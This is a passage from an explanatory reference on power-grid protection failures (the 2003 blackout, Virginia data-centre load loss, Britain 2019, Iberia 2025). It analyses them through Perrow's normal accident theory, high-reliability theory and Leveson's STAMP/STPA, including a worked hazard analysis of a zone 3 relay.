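Both automatic systems worked as their owners had designed them to. The load loss came from their interaction, and the safety engineer Nancy Leveson would call it a component interaction accident. A limit of four dips would not have helped, since the fourth dip came only five seconds after the third. With a limit of five, the counter would not have acted, because no one-minute period contained more than four dips. If the utility had waited 61 seconds instead of 16 before the second attempt and kept the later intervals the same, no one-minute period would have contained three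 dips. But the line would then have stayed out longer after any temporary fault that outlasted the first attempt.

Losing demand raised the frequency to 60.047 hertz and the voltage to as much as 107 per cent of normal. NERC judged that neither threatened reliability, though operators had to switch off capacitors to lower the voltage. They had not anticipated the loss, because planners had traditionally studied sudden losses of generation rather than losses of demand this large. NERC also warned that such loads could cause trouble if they all reconnected at once.

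### What NERC did next

In its January 2025 review, NERC advised grid operators and planners to require models of how large loads respond to faults, to study how much demand could drop at once, and to consider such loads when setting up reclosing. It left open whether large loads should have to register with NERC and whether its standards needed changing. That March, NERC (2025) described the counting rule as "3 strikes you're out" and set out to make the industry more aware of it. In another presentation, NERC (2025) said it still needed to find out exactly how every facility rides through a dip.

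In September 2025 NERC sent a Level 2 alert to the companies that plan and run the grid. This kind of alert recommends actions and requires a response, but it is not a binding reliability standard. By then, incident reviews had found more than 1,000 megawatts of unexpected load reductions across several events in 2024 and 2025, according to *NERC Level 2 Industry Recommendation*, by the compliance consultancy Certrec. NERC's *Incident Review* (2026) covers cryptocurrency mines that reduced their load during faults that protection cleared normally.

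### Who could have known the total

| | Small generators in Britain | Data centres in Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the threshold | Owners or installers, guided by national rules | Data centre owners and equipment makers |
| What it protected | People and equipment on an isolated network | Computers and their cooling |
| Shared signal | Frequency nationwide; voltage near the fault | Voltage near the fault |
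| Effect of the trips | Frequency fell faster, which could trip more generators | Frequency and voltage rose, but this caused none of the later dips |
| Who could have estimated the total | The system operator, from incomplete records | The utility, if it had asked the owners about their counters |

The British operator had much more warning but could not measure the risk precisely. Ofgem asked the industry about this after the outage, and its *Next steps on visibility of distributed generation* reports that respondents agreed the limited information was a significant problem. In Virginia, the utility knew its reclosing sequence and each data centre knew its counting rule. Someone who compared the two could have predicted the trip without real-time measurements.

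In both cases, the rules did not adequately account for how many devices would respond to the same signal. Britain changed the settings on larger generators first, which made sense when each site required a visit, but the small generators left on the old threshold added up to hundreds of megawatts. NERC had not settled whether its standards should cover data centres, even though many disconnecting at once could remove as much demand as a large power station supplies.

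The owner of a small generator, say 1 megawatt, also has little reason to change its relay setting, because the owner would pay for the change while nearly all the benefit would go to other people. The British programme therefore paid owners to make the change, with an average of about £3,100 per approved application in the first round. The £6 million total was less than a sixth of what the operator had been spending each year to keep those relays from tripping.

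## Perrow's theory of normal accidents applied to protection

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in which much of the reactor core melted, the sociologist Charles Perrow concluded that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. He called these normal accidents and set out the theory in 1984. He later described the 2003 blackout as a normal accident, but that description is hard to sustain under his own definitions. A blackout that spreads through relays working as set does look like a good example, because no broken part explains it.

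### Complexity, coupling and two kinds of accident

Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* classifies systems by interactive complexity and coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect one another in ways that designers didn't anticipate and operators can't quickly understand. Such systems have feedback loops, controls that act on each other and parts that can fail from a common cause, and their operators have only indirect information about what is happening. In a linear system, a failure disrupts the later steps of a familiar sequence.

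A tightly coupled system has little slack. Its steps can't be delayed or reordered, and its only buffers and substitutes are those designed into it. A dam is tightly coupled but linear, so people can understand why it failed but can't contain the failure. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since it can find a substitute for an absent teacher and delay or retract a bad decision. Perrow considers a nuclear plant both complex and tightly coupled.

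Most accidents are component failure accidents, which people could have prevented by keeping a part, a procedure or a person from failing. In a system accident, two or more failures interact in a way nobody anticipated and defeat the safeguards. The Three Mile Island accident involved four failures. Three had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any of the four on its own. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of Perrow's 1984 book, distinguishes the two kinds of accident by whether the designers had anticipated the interaction. Perrow calls system accidents normal because they result from the system's structure, though he expects them to be rare.

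### Where the grid belongs

Perrow's 1984 chart groups power grids with dams and rail transport as tightly coupled but linear systems. On that view, failures on a grid should spread fast but in ways people can follow. *Keeping the Lights On* (Brown, 2018), an electrical engineer's comparison of accident theories, attributes the tight coupling to the high cost of storing electricity.

The linear label is harder to defend. Brown notes that a disturbance in Atlanta can appear in frequency measurements in Albany, New York. Brummitt, Hines and colleagues (2013) point out in *Transdisciplinary electric power grid science* that one failure can set off others hundreds of miles away.

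Perrow later moved towards this view. In *The Next Catastrophe*, Perrow (2007) calls the grid interactively complex as well as tightly coupled and describes the 2003 blackout as a series of small, independent failures. An engineer at MISO, the regional coordinator, corrected a problem in the software that estimated the state of the grid, but went to lunch without switching it back on. Forty-five minutes later, FirstEnergy's alarm software began to fail. The server running it failed too, and the program didn't work on the backup server either. Meanwhile, lines were touching trees that FirstEnergy hadn't trimmed.

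In this account, Perrow writes about control rooms and maintenance and mentions relays only in passing. He notes that small shifts in power flow can set off chain reactions of tripping, and that a relay with a faulty setting caused the 1965 blackout.

In the same chapter, Perrow writes that normal accidents are "quite rare" on grids and that single failures, such as an overload in hot weather, are much more likely to cause trouble. US demand grew by 35 per cent in the 1990s while capacity grew by 18 per cent, and he thinks large failures under those conditions can be explained without an elaborate theory. He is more struck by how reliable grids had been without central control.

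He argues that the decline happened because deregulation tightened the coupling. Utilities had built the links between their systems as insurance against a sudden loss of power, and did not use them steadily. From the 1990s, traders used them to sell power over long distances. A link already carrying a heavy flow has less spare capacity for an emergency. The way people use the grid can therefore change its place on the chart, even if they add no equipment.

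### How protection changes the coupling

During a short circuit, a relay loosens the coupling between the damaged line and everything else by isolating the fault.

During an overload, a relay can tighten the coupling. The overloaded lines of 2003 might have stayed in service for many minutes while they heated up, giving operators time to disconnect customers or redirect power. Zone 3 relays removed that slack by tripping the lines sooner.

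Protection also has several of the features that Perrow associates with complexity. A distance relay has only indirect information about faults, because it infers them from a ratio that heavy load can also produce. In Spain, trips on high voltage formed a feedback loop. In Virginia, the utility's reclosing sequence interacted with counters in data centres. In Britain, one frequency signal reached small generators across the country.

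Backup protection adds more interactions. In a grid of 100 lines with a relay at each end, if each relay responds only to its own line, there are 200 pairs of a relay and a line that can trip it. If three other lines continue from each relay's far station, adding a zone 3 element that reaches into them creates another 600 pairs. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow argues that typical precautions make a system more complex and may create new categories of accident. At Chernobyl, for example, tests of a new safety system helped produce the meltdown.

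Engineers can avoid the long reach by putting a second relay in the same station, but if the relays share a battery, its failure can disable both. Both kinds of backup therefore add complexity in Perrow's sense, but going without backup is also dangerous, as the West Wing event showed. Perrow's argument identifies a drawback of backup that a count of missed faults would leave out, but engineers can't use it to determine whether the drawback outweighs the benefit.

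Perrow also describes a dilemma over whether control should be central or local. Tightly coupled systems need central decisions, because only people at the top can see the whole system and there is no time for discussion. But if the system is also complex, decisions need to be local, because only people close to the trouble can make sense of an unexpected combination of failures. On a grid, there may be no one who can see the whole system. Brummitt and colleagues write that hundreds of organizations operate parts of each synchronized grid and that none knows the state of the whole.

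A relay acts locally, so it lacks a view of the wider grid. An engineer decided its response months or years earlier, so it also can't interpret an unexpected situation as a local operator might.

### Whether relay-driven cascades are normal accidents

The 2003 cascade had the speed and confusion that Perrow describes, and operators could not follow events, let alone intervene. Overbye (2025), an engineer who visited FirstEnergy for the US Department of Energy days after the blackout, recalls in a lecture that few people had thought the system was close to a catastrophe. NERC's summer 2003 assessment did not list Ohio as an area of particular concern.

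But protection engineers already knew that relays could trip on load. The 1965 blackout began when a backup relay on a line from an Ontario power station tripped on load rather than on a fault. Lerner (2014), in *What's wrong with the electric grid?*, cites a more general warning from John Casazza, a former utility executive who predicted in 1998 that deregulation would increase the risk of blackouts. His prediction is weaker evidence because it did not concern relay settings.

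Whether an accident was anticipated depends on how specifically it is described. Nobody foresaw the exact order in which the lines tripped, but that is true of almost any accident. In general terms, someone has usually warned that a blackout is possible. It is more useful to ask what the people who chose the settings could have checked. They could have checked the margin of each relay on its own line, but could not easily have checked how the relays of several companies would act together.

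The 2003 blackout more clearly fails Perrow's other condition, that a normal accident happens even though "everyone tries very hard to play safe" (Perrow, 2012, *Getting to Catastrophe*). He excludes Chernobyl, Bhopal and Fukushima because he blames them on management failures. His 2007 account of the blackout says that FirstEnergy had cut maintenance on its lines. *Electrical blackouts*, an analysis from Carnegie Mellon University, adds that competing companies did not share data as the situation worsened, and that they could not interpret some of the data they did share because they hadn't tracked changes others had made to the grid.

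One could defend Perrow by separating the blackout into two stages. Neglect explains how FirstEnergy lost its first three 345-kilovolt lines, but the owners of relays in Michigan had no part in that and had installed backup protection to make the grid safer. However, their zone 2 relays reached too far, so it is doubtful that they had tried as hard as they could.

The other events in which protection disconnected generation or load give mixed results.

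| Event | Had anyone anticipated the interaction? | Had the people involved tried hard to be safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio and Michigan, 2003 | Tripping on load, yes; so many trips in succession, apparently not | FirstEnergy had not; less clear for owners of other relays |
| Britain, 2019 | Yes, six years earlier | Largely, though reserves did not cover all the known risk |
| Virginia, 2024 | Apparently not | Apparently yes |
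| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | In part, since plants had tripped on high voltage six days before | Disputed |

The Virginia event comes closest to a system accident, although it was only an incident and no blackout followed. Perrow's definition requires two or more failures to interact, but in Virginia a single equipment failure set off devices that did what their owners wanted. Nancy Leveson has criticized Perrow's theory for relying on failures.

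A near miss in Ontario in May 2005 has the separate failures that Perrow's definition requires. He describes how an operator's switching mistake after maintenance caused a short circuit on a 500-kilovolt line, and a circuit breaker then took three times as long as it should have to open. Power swung back and forth four times before the grid settled. The utility said the outcome showed the system was safe. Its engineers, who were on strike, said a blackout across two countries had been about 18 seconds away. But slow breakers are a familiar problem, and engineers install backup protection partly because of them, so this combination was foreseeable too.

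All these interactions are easy to understand afterwards, but to find the one in Virginia beforehand, someone would have had to know which two documents to compare. A grid with 1,000 kinds of automatic device or setting has 499,500 pairs to check, before considering groups of three. Perrow is therefore right that some harmful interactions will probably escape notice. That doesn't make any particular interaction unavoidable, and tripping on load was among the easiest to find.

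### Testing the theory by the size of the grid

If the dangers of integration outweigh its benefits, larger grids should be less reliable. Mazur and Metcalfe (2012) compared three US grids of different sizes using data from 2007 to 2010 and found no relation between size and reliability. They concluded that the theory does not predict how power systems perform.

Brown objects that the data cover only about three years and leave out the 2003 blackout, while normal accidents may be decades apart. A simple calculation supports her. Suppose one grid has a great cascade every 15 years on average and the other two have one every 30 years. Over three years, the expected number of cascades on all three grids together is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4. If they occur independently, the probability of seeing none at all is

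e^(−0.4) ≈ 0.67

There is therefore a two-in-three chance that the grids would look equally safe, even though one is twice as dangerous as the others. The study also tests a slightly different claim from Perrow's, which is about complexity and coupling rather than size. A small grid running near its limits can be more tightly coupled than a large one with plenty of spare capacity.

Perrow's figures on deregulation have a similar weakness. He reports 41 major US outages in the first half of the 1990s, affecting 355,000 customers on average, and 58 in the second half, affecting 410,000. Both periods are short, and demand was outgrowing capacity at the time. He concedes that it would take two or three decades to estimate what deregulation did to reliability.

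Longer records offer some support for the theory, because very large blackouts are far more common than independent failures could explain. Brown cites an analysis of 22 years of outages in the eastern and western North American grids, in which blackout sizes followed a power law. If components failed independently, the researchers would expect the probability of a blackout to fall exponentially with its size. If one blackout in ten exceeds 1,000 megawatts, only one in ten billion would exceed 10,000 megawatts under an exponential distribution, compared with one in 100 under a power law in which the probability is inversely proportional to size.

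This is good evidence that one failure makes others more likely. It is weaker evidence of complexity, because overloads can produce the same dependence on a grid as simple as the earlier three-line example, where the sequence of failures is easy to understand.

### California's control room

Rival researchers study organizations that have fewer accidents than expected for their technology. They attribute this to training, learning from experience and making safety a goal at every level. Perrow calls their work high reliability theory and notes that the political scientist Scott Sagan found it less convincing than normal accident theory when he applied both to accidents and near misses in the US nuclear defence system. Brown considers the two approaches compatible, although their conclusions differ.

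Emery Roe and Paul Schulman (2008), in *High Reliability Management*, applied the approach to the control room of the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's transmission grid. They began their research in 2001, during the state's electricity crisis, and found that operators kept the grid running largely by improvising in real time, using their experience to recognize patterns and work out what might happen next. Roe and Schulman divided this work into four modes, according to how volatile the grid was and how many options the operators had.

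| | Many options | Few options |
|---|---|---|
| Low volatility | "Just in case": operators rely on ample reserves | "Just this way": they impose order, for example by disconnecting customers |
| High volatility | "Just in time": they combine resources as needs change | "Just for now": they use quick fixes that may cause trouble later |

In California's rolling blackouts during the crisis, operators deliberately disconnected some customers in turn so that everyone else could stay connected. FirstEnergy's operators needed to do something similar before Sammis-Star tripped, but they didn't know how few options they had left.

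Perrow's book gives an example of a person noticing a problem that an automatic system missed. On 24 May 1999 a trader at Enron, an energy company, tried to send 2,900 megawatts over a path with a capacity of 15 megawatts. California's automatic system offered suppliers money to relieve the congestion. A woman in the control room thought the request made no sense and telephoned to ask whether it was a mistake. The trader said it wasn't, and her call didn't stop the price from rising by 70 per cent that afternoon.

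Once relays are tripping within seconds of each other, even an excellent operator can do almost nothing. In Spain, 27 seconds passed between the first large trip and the collapse. An operator's skill can help only before that point, and in 2003 there was time to use it. *The 2003 Northeast Blackout* (Minkel, 2008) describes about an hour and a half of line losses during which operators tried to work out what was happening. With a working alarm system and the kind of experience Roe and Schulman describe, they might have shed load in time.

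Good operators can also make matters worse without knowing it. Before the Iberian blackout, Spanish and French operators damped the oscillations, but their measures raised the voltage. This resembles Roe and Schulman's "just for now" mode, in which solving one problem may create another.

The long record of mostly uninterrupted supply does not settle whether Perrow's theory or high-reliability theory is better. The National Academies' *Enhancing the Resilience of the Nation's Electricity System* (2017) calls it impressive that large, long outages have been relatively few, given how many things can disrupt a grid. High-reliability researchers can credit skilled organizations for this, but Perrow also expects system accidents to be rare.

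### What looser coupling would cost

Perrow thinks society should abandon some dangerous systems, but not power grids. He estimates that a blackout of two to four days might kill one or two dozen people. For the grid, he mainly recommends restricting long-distance transmission until the lines can safely handle it, regulating traders more strictly and stopping ownership and generation from becoming more concentrated. More generally, he favours dividing systems into modules so that a failure in one doesn't spread to the others.

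Splitting a grid stops some cascades at the boundary but leaves each part with less help. The earlier example grid stores 200,000 megawatt-seconds, and losing a 1,000-megawatt plant makes its frequency fall at 0.125 hertz per second. If engineers divide it into four equal grids, each stores 50,000 megawatt-seconds, and the same loss makes the frequency fall at 0.5 hertz per second. Each part also needs enough reserve to cover the loss of its largest plant, so the total reserve rises from 1,000 to 4,000 megawatts. Splitting therefore loosens the links between the parts but leaves less time to react within each one.

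Smaller plants would solve this problem, as long as their relays don't all trip at once. If the largest plant in each part produced 250 megawatts, the frequency would again fall at 0.125 hertz per second and the reserves would again total 1,000 megawatts. Smaller gas plants need not be expensive. Perrow cites a US government report from 2000 that found some gas turbines were most efficient at 400 megawatts and others could be efficient at 10. Nuclear plants and large offshore wind farms are harder to scale down without losing the savings that come with size.

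Long-distance links also bring in cheaper power and connect windy or sunny regions to cities. Brummitt and colleagues note that renewable generation may make the grid more resilient, but that the links it needs can spread risk between regions. In simulations Brown describes, enlarging a grid reduced risk up to a certain size, beyond which the danger of large blackouts outweighed the benefit of fewer small ones. Moderate connection may therefore be best, but the right amount depends on the grid.

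Setting relays to tolerate more overload loosens the coupling by giving operators more time to respond, and it keeps the links in service. The gain may not last, because Brummitt and colleagues warn that economic pressure can quickly use up new capacity. Companies might respond to more tolerant relays by running their lines closer to the limit.

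## Leveson's theory applied to a relay

Perrow's definition of a system accident requires two or more failures. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argues that an accident can happen without any failure. Her theory is therefore a better fit than his for relays that worked as set, and it comes with a method for finding dangerous interactions while a system is still being designed.

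### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

*A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) defines reliability as the probability that a component will behave according to its specification over time and under given conditions. An engineer can establish a valve's reliability by studying the valve alone. But whether the valve is safe depends on what the rest of the plant does when it opens or closes, so Leveson considers it meaningless to ask whether a valve on its own is safe.

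A bench test of the relay at Sammis could have confirmed that it tripped at the right impedance after the right delay, but not that other lines could pick up the load. Making the relay more reliable would not have helped. Suppose a relay follows its setting 99 times out of 100, and engineers add a second relay with the same setting so that either can open the breaker. If the two fail independently, at least one will follow the setting 9,999 times out of 10,000. The second relay protects the line better against faults, but it also makes the line more likely to trip on load.

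Leveson's example of an accident without failures comes from a chemical plant in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of cooling water to its condenser. The programmers had been told to make the computer sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were if anything went wrong in the plant. The computer had just added catalyst and begun to increase the flow of cooling water when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and left the controls as they were. The water stayed at a low flow, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped through the relief valve into the atmosphere.

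In 2004 Leveson still used Perrow's term, system accident, for such cases. In *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, a thesis Leveson supervised, Thomas (2013) calls them component interaction accidents and notes that they can occur when a system operates exactly as designed. The spread of the 2003 blackout through zone 2 and zone 3 relays qualifies, but the blackout as a whole doesn't, because alarm software failed and lines touched trees. The loss of data centre load in Virginia is a purer case because it involved only one equipment failure.

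### Safety as a control problem

Leveson calls her model STAMP, for Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes. Its basic concept is the constraint, a limit on behaviour that keeps the system out of a dangerous state. The chemical plant lacked the constraint that cooling water must flow whenever catalyst does. The programmers could have enforced it by making the computer open the water valve first. In STAMP, an accident happens because nobody imposed the necessary constraint or because the controls failed to enforce it.

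She prefers this to describing an accident as a chain of events, because investigators have to choose where the chain starts and what links the events. In 1995 an airliner near Cali, Colombia, turned towards mountains after a pilot typed "R" instead of "ROZO" into the flight computer. An investigator could link these two events by blaming the pilots for not checking the entry, the airline for its training, the computer for its poor feedback, or the chart for labelling the beacon "R". A chain for the 2003 blackout could likewise start with the trees, the alarm software or the reach of a relay.

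In STAMP, a controller is any person, organization or device that enforces a constraint. Leveson takes four conditions that every controller needs from the cybernetics researcher Ross Ashby, and a zone 3 relay meets all of them.

| What a controller needs | In a zone 3 relay |
|---|---|
| A goal | Disconnect a fault that nearer protection has missed |
| A way to act | Open the breaker |
| A model of the process | There is an uncleared fault if the apparent impedance stays inside the circle until the timer runs out |
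| Feedback | Current and voltage at one end of the line |

A relay's setting is its model, in Leveson's broad sense of the term. Such a model may contain only one or two variables, as in a thermostat, or the great many that air traffic control needs, and it can be built into the control logic.

The relay's feedback is also limited. After a trip, the current on the line falls to zero whether the relay has cleared a fault or disconnected a healthy line. The relay's measurements don't show that the neighbouring lines are now overloaded.

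Leveson applies the same loop to people and institutions. Engineers control the relay through its setting, companies control their engineers through policies and budgets, and regulators control companies through standards. She notes that when a higher level would respond too slowly, the remedy is often to delegate control to a lower one. Relays act alone for this reason, which makes the limits set by higher levels more important.

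### What Leveson and colleagues reject in Perrow and his rivals

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept much of Perrow's argument, including that complexity and tight coupling raise risk and that redundancy can backfire. For example, in 1966 a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

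They reject Perrow's conclusion that accidents in such systems are inevitable. They think he reached it because redundancy was the only engineering remedy he considered. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design, loosen its coupling or add an interlock that prevents a dangerous combination of actions. This criticism is somewhat unfair to Perrow, who recommends dividing systems into modules, but it is a good reply to the claim that every precaution adds complexity. Cutting the trees under FirstEnergy's lines, for example, would have prevented the faults that began the 2003 sequence without adding any devices.

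Dulac and colleagues also rank protection systems, along with redundancy, among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a design safe. Grid designers can only partly follow that advice, because lightning will cause short circuits whatever they do.

Perrow doubts that anyone can foresee every interaction in a complex system. Dulac and colleagues reply that designers don't need to, just as a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without listing every way a ship might sink. Load shedding is a grid's closest equivalent. In 2003 it might have confined the outage regardless of what had overloaded the lines. In Spain, however, shedding raised a voltage that was already too high, so the designers of load shedding would have needed to anticipate at least the kind of emergency it would face.

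The criticism of high-reliability theory is harsher. Its researchers studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control, firefighting teams and utility grid management, and concluded that good organizations could run complex, tightly coupled systems with very few accidents. According to Dulac and colleagues, the systems they studied are neither complex nor tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. Air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far apart.

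That is convincing for air traffic control but much less so for power grids. A controller can delay a plane, but a grid operator can't delay the flow of electricity while deciding where it should go. The objection is therefore weaker against the work on California's control room than against the work on carriers.

High-reliability researchers cite the fact that even the lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier can abort a landing as an example of local authority. Dulac and colleagues note that the sailor has authority only to abort. A relay is just as limited, since it can open a line but can't order anyone to reduce the load. But an aborted landing normally leaves the pilot free to try again, whereas a trip moves power onto other lines that may not have the capacity to carry it.

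### A short STPA of a zone 3 relay

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the hazard analysis built on STAMP. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, lists flawed assumptions, missing requirements and interactions between systems among the causes STPA can help anticipate. An analyst first defines the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then maps who or what controls the system. The analyst next lists control actions that would be unsafe in some circumstances, and finally identifies the scenarios that could produce them.

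The analysis that follows is this reference's own illustration, not a published study, and it covers a generic zone 3 relay on a high-voltage line. There are two losses:

- L1: customers across a wide area lose their supply.
- L2: a fault destroys equipment or injures someone.

The hazards are conditions of the grid that could lead to these losses:

- H1: a fault stays connected for longer than equipment or nearby generators can tolerate. This can lead to L1 or L2.
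- H2: a healthy line disconnects when the rest of the grid can't carry its load. This can lead to L1.

The safety constraint has to require backup protection to disconnect a fault before it does serious damage if nearer protection has missed it, and to leave a healthy line in service for as long as its conductors can safely carry the load.

STPA has four standard categories of unsafe control action. The relay has only one action to examine, the trip.

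| Kind of unsafe action | Example for the zone 3 relay | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Trip not given | Nearer protection fails to clear a fault, and the fault is beyond the relay's reach | H1 |
| Trip given when it causes harm | The relay trips a healthy, heavily loaded line that the grid needs | H2 |
| Trip too early or too late | Too early: the relay trips before a nearer one has had time to clear the fault. Too late: equipment is already damaged or generators have fallen out of step | H2 if early, H1 if late |
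| Trip applied for the wrong duration | Too short: the signal ends before the breaker has opened. Too long: the line stays out of service after the reason for the trip has gone | H1 if short, H2 if long |

The first and second kinds correspond to the old conflict between dependability and security. The table also includes how long the line stays out of service, which the usual definitions of those two terms leave out. Sammis-Star, for instance, stayed out even though it had no fault.

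West Wing is an example of a trip that came too late, and Sammis-Star of one that did harm.

### The state that the relay's model lacks

An analyst explains a harmful trip by checking each part of the control loop. The breaker at Sammis opened when the relay signaled it to, and the investigators reported no defect in the relay or error in its measurements. The remaining possible cause is the relay's model, which classifies every condition of the line as either "fault" or "no fault".

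| Condition of the line | Relay's classification | What the constraint requires |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary load | No fault | Stay connected |
| Fault that nearer protection clears in time | No fault, because the timer doesn't run out | Stay connected |
| Fault that nearer protection misses | Fault | Trip |
| Overload the grid can bear for twenty minutes, at normal voltage | No fault | Stay connected while someone reduces the load |
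| The same overload, at low voltage | Fault | Stay connected while someone reduces the load |

The last two rows describe the same situation, but the relay puts them in different classes. With the reach of 120 ohms from the earlier example, and a line carrying 1,200 MVA at a load angle of 45 degrees, the relay's measurement is outside the trip zone at full voltage but inside it at 90 per cent voltage. Operators would need to do the same thing in both cases.

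The Sammis-Star line was overloaded for 24 minutes. The relay classed it as unfaulted for nearly all that time, then as faulted for the last second or two. Neither classification led anyone to disconnect customers, which is what the overload required.

Leveson describes a similar error in the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft's legs unfolded during the descent, a sensor produced spurious signals. Following its requirements, the software took these signals as a sign of touchdown and shut off the engines, and the spacecraft crashed. The legs had also behaved as specified. In each case, designers chose a signal that usually accompanied the condition they cared about, but missed another condition that could produce the same signal.

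Adding a third state called "overload" to the relay's logic would help only if the relay also had a measurement that separates overload from a distant fault, and an action other than tripping or waiting. Even then, it couldn't calculate how long the line can safely carry the overload from current and voltage alone, because that also depends on the wind and the line's ground clearance.

Thomas's thesis offers a more systematic way to look for missing states. The analyst lists the variables that matter, gives each a few possible values and checks every combination twice, once for the danger of acting and once for the danger of not acting. For zone 3, suppose the fault variable has three values (none, cleared by nearer protection, uncleared), the loading has three (within the rating, bearable for twenty minutes, not bearable) and the grid either can or can't survive losing the line. That makes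 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations, which the relay sorts into two classes. An analyst can check all 18 without knowing which lines will fail.

### Where someone could have set the missing constraint

Leveson says control can fail at any level in three ways: the constraint is missing, people communicate it badly to the level below, or they don't enforce it. For zone 3 relays, the levels run from the engineer who calculates a setting, at the bottom, to the body that writes reliability standards, at the top.

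The settings engineer, who was closest to the relay, wanted it to detect a fault beyond the transformer at Star, and the calculation apparently served that goal. If the relay had also been required not to trip at any load the line could carry for twenty minutes, the engineer would have compared the trip zone with the line's emergency rating at low voltage. If no reach could meet both requirements, the engineer would at least have known that the line needed another form of backup.

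That check depends on the line's rating, so an engineer who applies it correctly with an outdated rating could still choose a dangerous setting. With FirstEnergy's emergency limit for Sammis-Star, the margin NERC later recommended allows a reach of about 51 ohms at a load angle of 30 degrees. With the lower limit that neighbouring companies were using, it allows about 63 ohms, because a lower rating requires the relay to tolerate less load. The line's apparent impedance just before it tripped was between about 63 and 70 ohms, so using the lower limit would have removed most of the margin.

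The owner could have prevented this by requiring a review of the relay whenever anyone changed the line's rating. It could also have given its control room the load at which each relay would trip. The relay in the earlier example could trip 243 amperes below FirstEnergy's thermal limit, so an operator who knew only that limit would think the line could carry more current than the relay allowed. If an owner decides a long reach is necessary, its operators have to treat the relay's trip point as a limit on the line.

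System operators and regional coordinators study the effects of losing a particular line. They could have included the trip points of the remaining relays in those studies, and limited power flows so that one loss would not push a second line into its trip zone. This would have required settings from every owner in the region. The task force found that nobody had tried to coordinate settings across the Northeast, so the constraint was missing at this level rather than badly enforced.

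A standards body can set a minimum margin for all owners without knowing the state of the grid at any given moment. NERC recommended such a margin after the 2003 blackout, and PRC-023 now requires one. Leveson warns that standards can take years to develop and may fall behind practice. This one came very late, since a backup relay had tripped on load at the start of the 1965 blackout.

A check by the settings engineer might have been enough to prevent the Sammis-Star trip. Preventing the later trips in Ohio and Michigan would have required similar care by engineers at several companies, none of which could instruct the others. Of the four levels, only the standards body could have imposed the same margin on all the companies.

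Leveson also expects designers to tell operators what their design assumes, and operators to report back when those assumptions stop holding. An owner that classifies a trip on load as correct breaks this feedback loop, because the engineer who chose the reach never learns that that setting caused trouble.

### What researchers have found with STPA on power systems

The published analysis closest to the relay example is *Modelagem e avaliação de subestação digital conforme padrão IEC 61850* (Cabral, 2024), a master's dissertation at the Federal University of Ceará in Brazil that applied STPA to the substation of a textile plant. The existing relays did not communicate with one another and coordinated by waiting different lengths of time. Cabral analysed a proposed replacement in which the relays would exchange messages.

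The analysis turned up examples of all four kinds of unsafe action:

- **Not given:** if a feeder's breaker fails to open during a moderate overload, no upstream relay trips.
- **Given when it causes harm:** maintenance staff connect equipment to earth while it is still live.
- **Wrong timing:** the backup for a failed breaker acts before the breaker has had time to open.
- **Wrong duration:** a trip signal continues for too long and burns out the breaker's coil.

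An overload of 650 amperes on one feeder divides between two identical transformers, so the relay on each should measure about 325. Those relays respond only above 345. When the feeder's breaker fails, neither relay trips and the overload continues, although every relay is working as set.

Cabral then fed test currents into real relays from two manufacturers. With the old scheme and a failed breaker, the relays never cleared the 650-ampere overload. With the new scheme, the feeder relay sent a message upstream and the backup tripped after 5.26 seconds. The new scheme also cut the response time for a short circuit with a working breaker from 109 to 24 milliseconds. When the communication network failed, the relays went back to coordinating by time.

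These results support the new protection scheme more than they support STPA. The speed came from the messages between relays, and an engineer who compared the thresholds could have found the missing trip without a formal method. STPA helped by making someone ask what would happen if the trip never came.

Controllers can also cause harm by acting late. In *Towards a Systematic Approach for Smart Grid Hazard Analysis and Experiment Specification*, Smith, Piatkowska and colleagues (2023) studied a neighbourhood network in which solar inverters adjust their reactive power to control voltage. They used a version of STPA that also covers cyberattacks. Injecting reactive power at the wrong moment, or failing to absorb it, could push the voltage too high. The Spanish plants on a fixed power factor similarly absorbed less as the voltage rose. Smith and colleagues also found that the voltage may start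 to oscillate if an inverter receives a correct instruction too late.

Smith and colleagues traced one possible delay to the wireless link that carries measurements inside a building. A poor design could slow this link, or an attacker could jam it. The analysis could not determine how much delay is dangerous, so they used the scenario to specify an experiment that would vary the length of the delay and the number of buildings affected, and measure the voltage along the line.

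*System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Hazard Analysis in Complex Systems* (Karatzas and Chassiakos, 2020) has the same gap. It analyses software that schedules household appliances to suit the grid, and examines nine control actions, such as asking the network operator for more capacity. It is unsafe to stop asking while the overload continues, so the matching constraint is to keep asking until it ends. It is also unsafe to ask too late, but the table gives the permitted delay as "TBD" (to be determined). Similarly, STPA can establish that a relay's zone 3 needs a margin above the load, but an engineer still has to calculate whether 150 per cent is enough.

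### Objections to STPA

As Cabral explains, STPA identifies behaviour to avoid but does not estimate how likely it is. This is a problem for protection engineers, who have to weigh missed faults against needless trips. The analysis of zone 3 identified both errors but provided no way to weigh them.

A harmful setting doesn't break at random, so records of failed relays provide no useful rate for it. But a utility could still estimate how often a line will carry a certain load at a certain voltage. Some engineers in the nuclear industry add unsafe actions from STPA to fault trees, which show how combinations of events lead to an accident. For relays, combining the methods seems better than using either alone.

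Leaving out probabilities has one advantage. An engineer who ranks scenarios by likelihood may discard the loss of several lines at once before considering what the relays would do, and this was the scenario that mattered in the 2003 blackout.

The result also depends on the analyst's choices, starting with the list of losses. If the owner of a line counts only damage to its own equipment, a trip on load leads to no loss, so the analyst would drop the second row of the table of unsafe actions and treat the trip as safe. STPA makes this choice visible because the analysis starts with a written list of losses, but it can't ensure that the owner includes losses to other companies' customers.

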